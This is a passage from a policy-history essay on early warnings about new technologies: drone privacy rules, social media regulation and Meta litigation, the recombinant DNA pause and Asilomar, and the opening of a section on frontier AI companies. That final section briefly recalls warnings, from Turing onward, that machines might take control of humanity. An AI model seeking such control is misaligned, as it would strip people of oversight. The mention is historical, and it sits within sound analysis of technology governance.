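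One disputed provision of the draft Part 108 would sometimes require piloted aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on it in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

### Did drones change privacy law?

Calo was right that drones would alarm people and that politicians would respond. Krauthammer's prediction of a folk hero roughly came true in Kentucky, where a father shot down a drone he believed was spying on his daughter and a judge dismissed the charges. But the state laws mostly apply only to drones. The Supreme Court's decisions from the 1980s still stand, so police who need a warrant to look into a garden with a drone may not need one to look from a helicopter.

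The larger changes in American surveillance law came from technologies less visible than drones. The Supreme Court limited police use of GPS trackers on cars in 2012 and of phone location records in 2018. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Calo had expected people to find the agency's network surveillance less salient than drones, but Snowden's leak made it salient enough for Congress to act.

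In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that had photographed most of the city every day. The ruling partly fits Calo's hopes, but the planes had pilots and the judges relied mainly on the phone location case. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington upheld an FAA rule that makes drones broadcast their own location and their operator's. That case concerned the privacy of drone operators rather than the people being watched.

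Calo's prediction also depended on drones quickly becoming common overhead, and the FAA prevented that. Part 107 kept most of them within sight of their pilots and away from crowds, so few Americans have lived under the constant hovering that Calo described. Part 107 was written for safety, but it probably protected privacy better than AUVSI's code did. Part 108 would remove much of that protection, and people's reaction to regular long-distance flights over their homes would test the prediction more fairly.

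## Promotion while others name the risks: social media

Unlike drone makers, who said little to the public while they lobbied Congress, social media companies promoted themselves to the public constantly and left others to describe the harms. They talked about friendship, sharing and free expression. Facebook's early mission, for example, was to "make the world more open and connected".

American officials warned about sexual predators on social media in 2005 and 2006. Users and regulators then complained about privacy, and from 2016 the debate shifted to elections and misused data. Since 2021 it has mostly concerned teenagers' mental health. Predators did not remain the main concern, yet the companies still avoided strict regulation for well over a decade, partly because of a law Congress passed before any of them existed.

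### A liability rule older than Facebook

In July 1995 *Time* magazine's cover showed a horrified child in front of a computer screen. The story relied on a study by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who had reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) reports that other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted its figures. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which tried to ban indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules a year later.

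Another part of the Act, Section 230, survived and became far more important. It dealt with a problem that two court cases had created. In 1991 a judge ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for defamatory material it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be responsible because it moderated its message boards. A company that moderated its boards therefore took on more legal risk than one that did not.

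Section 230 removed this penalty by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. If somebody posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but not the website. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that this holds even if the website knew about the post and left it up.

MySpace opened in 2003 and Facebook in 2004, so both started with a protection that Congress had designed for message boards. In a Texas case, the family of a 14-year-old girl sued MySpace in 2006, saying that a man she had met through the site had sexually assaulted her. She had joined at 13 by claiming to be 18, and the family argued that MySpace should have checked. A federal appeals court rejected the case under this protection in 2008 because it thought the family was really trying to hold MySpace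 responsible for what its users told each other. Companies rarely have to hand over internal documents in cases that end this early.

### The predator scare

By then, the danger in that case had become the first social media risk that many people heard about. Several state attorneys general and legislators called MySpace and Facebook a "predators' playground". They blamed strangers who used the sites to find children, and wanted to keep children off the sites or make the companies verify users' ages.

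In 2006 the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have blocked social networks in schools and libraries, with 410 votes in favour. The bill died in the Senate, and a second version never reached a vote. Thierer adds that many states considered their own limits on children's access in those years but enacted none.

The attorneys general got further by negotiating. In January 2008 they and MySpace announced a joint statement on safety, which led to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, a group of 29 internet businesses, non-profit groups, academics and technology companies. Harvard's Berkman Center ran the investigation and describes the arrangement in *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report on Enhancing Child Safety*. The task force delivered its report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), to 52 attorneys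 general that December.

The task force's findings did not support the scare. According to Dark Reading's *Online Sexual Predators Less A Threat Than Bullies*, the task force concluded that people did not commonly use social networks to solicit minors for sex. It found that bullying was common, mainly because so many young people used the sites to keep up with people they already knew, and that the minors most likely to see pornography online were those looking for it. It also concluded that no single technology, including age verification, would make children safe.

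Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, had helped to create the task force but complained that it relied on outdated research and played down the threat. Sceptics also had reason to doubt it because the companies under scrutiny had seats on it. But a separate national survey of young people supports its main finding. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Trends in Unwanted Online Experiences and Sexting*, reported that the share who had received an unwanted sexual solicitation online fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2005 and 9 percent in 2010. This was the danger officials stressed, and it shrank while the sites grew. Online harassment, which they stressed less, rose from 6 to 9 to 11 percent over the same period.

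Thierer, who worked at a free-market research centre, calls the episode a "technopanic" and uses it to argue that education and parental controls are usually better than regulation. Some of his evidence is weak, including a 2002 study that found very few abductions by strangers but came out before MySpace existed. Still, his article shows how a discredited warning can help people who oppose later warnings.

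The concern about predators also came back. In 2023 New Mexico sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and accused it of exposing children to sexual exploitation. A jury found against the company on 24 March 2026.

### Users object, and stay

Facebook's first big controversy of its own making concerned privacy. Until September 2006, users had to visit each friend's page to see what had changed. News Feed then collected these changes into one list, showing a break-up or a new photograph to all of a user's friends. Within days, hundreds of thousands of people joined a protest group on Facebook, which News Feed helped them find. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised and added privacy controls but kept the feature.

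News Feed then drove much of Facebook's growth in users and revenue, as Andrews recounts in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. Protesters had framed it as a threat to privacy. Few people yet asked what would happen when software chose the items most likely to hold each person's attention. Andrews thinks that in 2004 people in the industry equated connection with social good, and that clear evidence of its harms came later.

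In November 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. One man's wife learned from it about a diamond ring he had bought as a surprise. Zuckerberg apologised again and let people turn Beacon off, and the company closed it in 2009 while settling a lawsuit.

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine. It agreed to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to let outsiders audit its privacy practices for twenty years. Section 230 did not protect the company, because the case concerned its own statements, not its users' posts.

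By 2010 Facebook had moved from promotion to reassurance, at least on privacy. Zuckerberg told readers of *The Washington Post* that year, "You have control over how your information is shared."

### Elections and harvested data

After the 2016 American election, Zuckerberg said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories on Facebook had influenced the result. A year later the company estimated that posts by a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018, newspapers reported that a personality quiz had collected data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, including those of people who had never taken it. The quiz's maker had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

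The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over the scandal in 2019, but Congress passed no general privacy law. Europe had adopted one, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2016, two years before the scandal broke.

The largest penalty came in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). A jury had counted more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer law, so the penalty was about $580 per violation. The state's lawyers quoted Zuckerberg's 2010 article at the trial. Meta argued that the state had not shown that the company's statements harmed anyone, and says it will win on appeal. The jury rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. A campaigner who welcomed the ruling also warned about Meta's new AI assistant,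 so some distrust of the company has carried over to AI.

The New Mexico case suggests that reassurance can be legally riskier than promotion. If Facebook had advertised the pleasures of sharing without making promises about control, the state would have had much less to quote.

### Silence or concealment?

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook. Some concerned Instagram, which Facebook had owned since 2012. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Six months before the stories appeared, Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health.

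Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. The one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had problems with their body image. On eleven of the twelve issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. The company also pointed out that some findings came from as few as 40 teenagers.

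Those are reasonable objections to the headline figure, but they do less to explain why Facebook had not published the research. Whether keeping the surveys private was concealment depends on how much they revealed about the risk. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of what it did.

A stronger allegation emerged in November 2025, in court filings by school districts suing Meta. The districts described a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. They allege that Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But Meta could have published the result with that caveat, or run a better study.

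State officials have gone further than this evidence. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., who was suing Meta at the time, said that the company's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", News From The States reported. Outsiders have had trouble checking either side's account because, as Andrews notes, social media companies constantly run experiments but rarely share the results.

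### What researchers can show about harm

Independent researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a very weak correlation of about 0.06. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects that such averages mix social media with television and other uses, which hides a larger effect on girls who spend hours a day on apps such as Instagram. He also points to the rise in teenage depression since about 2012, when smartphones became common. Critics reply that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, and that much else changed in those years.

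Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, which allowed a better test. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys before and after the site reached their college, with colleges that didn't yet have it as a control. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. This comes much closer to showing cause than a correlation does, but it covers only university students and a far simpler product than today's apps. The economists published their study in 2022, using surveys from the years when officials were worrying about predators.

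A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee did think some features could harm some young people. How far a government should act on such evidence depends on whether companies must show that their products are safe or critics must show that the products are dangerous.

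### Laws in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks they create, including those to elections, children and mental health, and to take steps to reduce them. They must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

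Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) requires services to protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Campaigners for the law included the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of such material. The British government set out its plans in 2019 and the European Commission proposed its law in 2020, so Haugen's disclosures can't have prompted either.

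Australia chose a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator thought the rule covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. How this view of the risks became law is unusually easy to trace. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, says he took up the idea after his wife read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) and told him to do something about it.

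The regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before the rule began and again about three months later. The table gives some of the results, in percent, from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9 | 81.5 |
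| Children who thought those without social media were missing out | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3 | 33.3 |

Most children who had an account before the rule still had one. Half of those with an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which suggests that the companies' slow compliance mattered more than children's skill at getting around the rule. About two-thirds of children said the rule had made no difference to them. The survey had no comparison group in a country without such a rule, and three months is too short to say much about mental health. eSafety was still investigating whether platforms had broken the law. Meta has since said that 1.5 million teenage accounts were affected in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

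### The American trials

In the United States the main changes have come through the courts. Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its users' posts. An appeals court accepted this approach in May 2021, in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash, and their claim that its design was dangerous did not depend on treating Snapchat as a publisher.

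On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the same reasoning to whole platforms, finding Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) celebrated the verdict. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because she was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

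That argument may still succeed. In August a federal appeals court allowed some 2,400 similar suits to continue without deciding whether Section 230 defeats them (Stanciuc (2026), *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court held that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta could therefore win, but only after its documents and executives had appeared in court. It has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada case, citing both the First Amendment and Section 230 (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026)).

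A joint trial of claims by 29 states began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Georgia's attorney general called it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s.

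The terms deal directly with design. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, offer them a feed that does not use their personal data, and accept an independent auditor. The agreement needed court approval when the states announced it. It ended the trial before the jury could decide whether Meta had hidden what it knew. In October, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026).

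### Why regulation took so long

The House voted on a bill about social media only two years after Facebook opened, so a shortage of warnings does not explain the delay. But the early warnings led to remedies that had little to do with the later complaints. Blocking strangers or adding privacy settings does not stop a feed from keeping a teenager awake. If officials had worried about compulsive use in 2006, they might have paid for research on it sooner, but they would have been guessing, since the products that people now call addictive hardly existed.

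Slow evidence explains more of the delay. Researchers had to wait for teenagers to use the products for years, and the companies kept changing them. Yet some evidence was available long before anyone used it. The 2022 study of Facebook's arrival at colleges used surveys from the 2000s, and Meta could run experiments that no university could.

Section 230 made the shortage of evidence worse because, for years, courts dismissed many of the relevant lawsuits before companies could be forced to disclose what they knew. The Texas family who sued MySpace in 2006 complained about age checks, and state officials were still making the same complaint twenty years later. Once judges began to accept claims about design, the internal documents came out and the settlements followed within about five years.

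Section 230 can't be the whole reason for the delay. From 2000, European law protected websites only if they removed illegal material once they knew about it, which is weaker protection than Section 230 gives. Yet the EU and Britain didn't pass their main platform laws until 2022 and 2023. But European courts also make it harder to bring mass lawsuits and to obtain a company's documents, so Europe's experience doesn't show how much weaker protection would have achieved in the United States.

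Congress has been slow even when its members agree on the problem. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. An early warning from Facebook itself might have brought research forward by some years. But it would not have changed Section 230, so a family with a complaint like the one against MySpace would probably still have lost.

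## Scientists who warned about their own work: recombinant DNA

Unlike Facebook, molecular biologists gave early warning about their own work. In July 1974 eleven American researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, including some they had planned themselves. No accident had happened, and no law required them to speak.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it whenever it divides and may use it to make a protein such as insulin.

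### From a phone call to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan at a summer course. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, worried that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into people. Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to join DNA. Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

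Boyer described the technique in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning those who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, which the journal *Science* published that September, they warned that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" (Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*). They asked the Academy to set up a committee, and the Academy chose Berg to lead it.

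The committee replied in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. They asked scientists not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

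Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signers had some personal interest in the outcome. Cohen worked on plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and joined the letter after learning that no plasmid specialist had attended the planning meeting. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Cohen feared the committee would restrict plasmid research in particular and had threatened to publish a separate letter.

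### Matching the containment to the hazard

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The reporters had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

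For most of three days the scientists gave technical talks and argued about whose experiments were dangerous. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel how many had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had also warned that less sympathetic people would step in if scientists were not careful.

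The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. At the final vote only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen, who complained that nobody had seen the final wording.

The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment.

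| Level | Some of the precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria |
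| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful antibiotic |

Researchers were to defer some experiments entirely, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers expected to revise the containment levels as knowledge improved. AI companies later used similar rising levels in their safety policies.

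The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged the meeting to develop strains that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. If one experiment in 1,000 released a million bacteria, and one cell in 100 million could survive outside, each escape would have about a 1 percent chance of leaving a survivor. The risk per experiment would then be about one in 100,000. The risk is this low only if the strain is as weak as its designers think, so the organisers insisted on rigorous tests.

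An NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They covered NIH-funded research, so companies did not have to follow them. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the NIH both promoted and regulated its field, but it began with strict rules that the researchers had requested.

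### What the organisers left off the agenda

The Asilomar organisers deliberately avoided discussing biological weapons. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), reports that they expected the subject to cause an alarmist overreaction and justified leaving it out by citing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Baltimore later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was obeying the treaty (Jacobsen, 2026, in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent five scientists to Asilomar, was starting a large secret weapons programme.

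The organisers seem to have been unsure whether the treaty covered their technique. On 22 May 1975, Baltimore (1975) wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on behalf of the committee's American members. He said the potential for new weapons was "inherent in this technology" and asked whether the treaty banned such a use. He explained that the meeting had not discussed weapons because participants were more concerned about the health risks of current research. The committee therefore took the danger seriously enough to ask the government about it, but only after finishing its public account of the risks.

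The organisers treated the genetic alteration of humans in much the same way. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that leaving out the ethics of genetic engineering was "deliberate", partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, but it mostly dealt with liability and the public's right to a say in decisions. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, was already complaining in the year of the conference that "no explicit consideration was given to the broader social or ethical implications", as Inf'OGM records.

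The participants also gave little attention to money. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, but nobody told them. Nor did they discuss the part of the draft on checking that laboratories obeyed the rules, and the organisers dropped it from the published statement.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the third day of the Asilomar meeting, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. The signers wanted the pause to continue until the public could take part in the decision. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting. Sixteen months later, the group found policymakers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, more receptive.

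Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that needed more containment. The Asilomar rules had helped make the dispute possible, since a special laboratory, unlike an ordinary bench, needs building work and permission. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Residents who had read *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a deadly microbe, or seen the film, could already picture something similar. The city council's first hearing, on 23 June 1976, lasted until one in the morning. The NIH issued its guidelines the same day.

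Two weeks later the council voted to halt the disputed experiments for three months, a pause it later extended, and to appoint a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and a scientist who opposed the research, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. After months of review, it mostly accepted the scientists' safeguards. In February 1977 the council followed the board's advice and became the first in the country to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which largely turned the NIH guidelines into city rules.

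Congress considered going further. Early in 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 people, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Kennedy said the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Members had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law because scientists lobbied hard against them, the feared accidents did not happen, and Kennedy gave up on his bill.

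Berg spent much of this time defending research that the 1974 letter had called potentially dangerous. He called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether speaking out had been right, he said it had been right at the time but would not say whether he would do it again. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response". The scientists who gave the first warning had lost control of how others used it, but the Cambridge law and Ottinger's proposal both still relied on the containment rules those scientists had helped to write.

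### The guidelines loosen

In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but most participants had little experience with infectious disease. Asilomar's narrow membership, which kept other dangers off the agenda, may therefore have made participants more cautious about accidents.

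In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter noting that more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA had shown no sign of harm. This was encouraging but not conclusive on its own. Even if each study had been an independent test in which any harm would have been noticed, 250 harmless results would rule out only rates of harm above about 1.2 percent per study, with 95 percent confidence. The evidence about K-12 mattered more because it gave a reason to expect that the next thousand studies would be safe too.

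The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for *E. coli*, and in January 1980 moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most such work in the United States was unregulated.

### Did the warning earn trust?

Berg later wrote of the pause and the conference, "First and foremost, we gained the public's trust" (quoted in Sandwalk, 2007). He and Singer also argued that openness had helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation, and that starting with strict guidelines made officials willing to loosen them later.

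The claim that the warning made the public trust scientists more fits the first few weeks after Asilomar better than the next three years. Reporters who had attended wrote respectfully about the meeting, but the Cambridge hearings and the bills in Congress followed. If trust grew later, the long record of safe experiments could explain it without the warning. Some Americans probably respected scientists more for speaking up, but we can't measure that directly from the controversy.

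There is a better case that the warning helped scientists avoid bad law. By the time Congress took an interest, the NIH already had detailed rules, so the field would be regulated even if legislators did nothing. But without the Berg letter there might have been no bills to defeat. Baltimore thinks "things would have been a lot worse" if scientists had stayed quiet, presumably because somebody else would have raised the alarm. That is plausible, since Pollack, Mertz and Sinsheimer all had worries and Science for the People was ready to publicise them.

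Berg and Singer's defence is strongest on the loosening of the rules. The Asilomar statement had said that standards should change as evidence came in, and the NIH did change them. Berg and Singer contrasted this with governments that act only after a disaster, or keep strict rules after learning that a risk is small. Guidelines are easier to revise than laws, so the defeat of the federal bills may have made this flexibility possible.

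### Did scientists keep the decision for themselves?

The historian Susan Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" in an email quoted in *spineless again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, a campaign group to which Wright belongs. Wright argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses to keep the research going. Capron remembers lawyers openly telling the scientists that regulating themselves could keep others out, which supports part of Wright's argument.

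Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. Britain gave trade unions and representatives of the public seats on its advisory group from the start, whereas the NIH added a few outsiders to its committee only under pressure. Wright attributes the later loosening of the rules in both countries largely to commercial interests and fear of foreign competition. Companies did have a growing stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to sell products made with the technique, and the company's shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. But the evidence about K-12 also supported looser rules, so the timing cannot show which mattered more. British policy also ended up close to American policy, which suggests that a more representative committee would not by itself have kept the rules strict.

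In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that scientists reduced the debate to the risks they knew best, chiefly accidental escape from a laboratory, and then treated people with other concerns as ignorant of the science. In their view, later fights over genetically modified crops reopened questions that the Asilomar conference had excluded, such as deliberate release into the environment, ownership and effects on farmers.

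The guidelines support much of this, because setting containment levels doesn't settle whether anyone should alter human genes or own a living thing. But the scientists did predict in their statement that later large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause "serious problems", and they called for research first. Other people also raised ethical questions despite the agenda. In 1977, the biologist Ethan Signer said on the same television programme as Berg that the real issue was whether to do the work at all. The organisers had much more influence over the rules than over what people argued about.

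A broader group might have struggled to agree on anything in four days. Sheldon Krimsky, another historian of the episode, suggested inviting environmental and occupational health groups but conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues, as Fredrickson notes. The NIH or Congress could still have held a separate inquiry into weapons or human genetics. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of self-regulation, not its particular rules. Berg and Baltimore returned to that model in 2015, when they joined a call for a worldwide pause on gene edits that people could pass on to their children, but this time the discussion included ethics from the start.

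### Back to Asilomar in 2025

More than 300 people met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for an anniversary conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They came from six continents and included early-career researchers and indigenous organisations, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Biological weapons were on the agenda this time. The other themes were AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms outside conventional containment, and how to frame the field's future (Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026)).

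The participants produced 27 "entreaties" rather than voting on a single statement. Each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers before publication (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Biosafety Now reports agreement on red lines against biological weapons and mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise such organisms.

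Despite the wider guest list, an open statement issued during the meeting disputed its democratic legitimacy and opposed self-regulation by scientists (publicised in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). The entreaties are not binding, and Rice University archived them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). In 1975 the NIH could turn a statement from Asilomar into working rules within a day because it funded so much of the research. Companies now do a large share of the work, so no single funder could do the same.

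## Companies that warn about their own products: frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned that their work could end in catastrophe while raising money and releasing ever stronger models. The biologists who asked for a pause in genetic engineering in 1974, by contrast, had no products to sell. The AI companies also wrote detailed safety policies. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have since turned parts of those policies into law, but the companies have often opposed bills that would require more.

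### Others had spoken first

The warning that people might lose control of intelligent machines predates today's AI companies. Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would at some stage "take control", though few people heard it. The idea reached a far larger audience in 2014, when Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

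Journalists and academics also warned about bias before the companies did. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time. Wang and Barocas (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators had spent years applying existing law to predictive software in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits before ChatGPT appeared.

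The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with dangers of this kind by treating AI rather like a lift or a medical device, sorting each system by its intended purpose. A program for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, so its maker would have to check its data and provide for human oversight before selling it. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. Legislators added such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts.

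The companies' claim to have spoken first is therefore narrow. They were among the first to tell American lawmakers that the most capable models needed their own rules, regardless of how they were used.

### From a charter to the Senate

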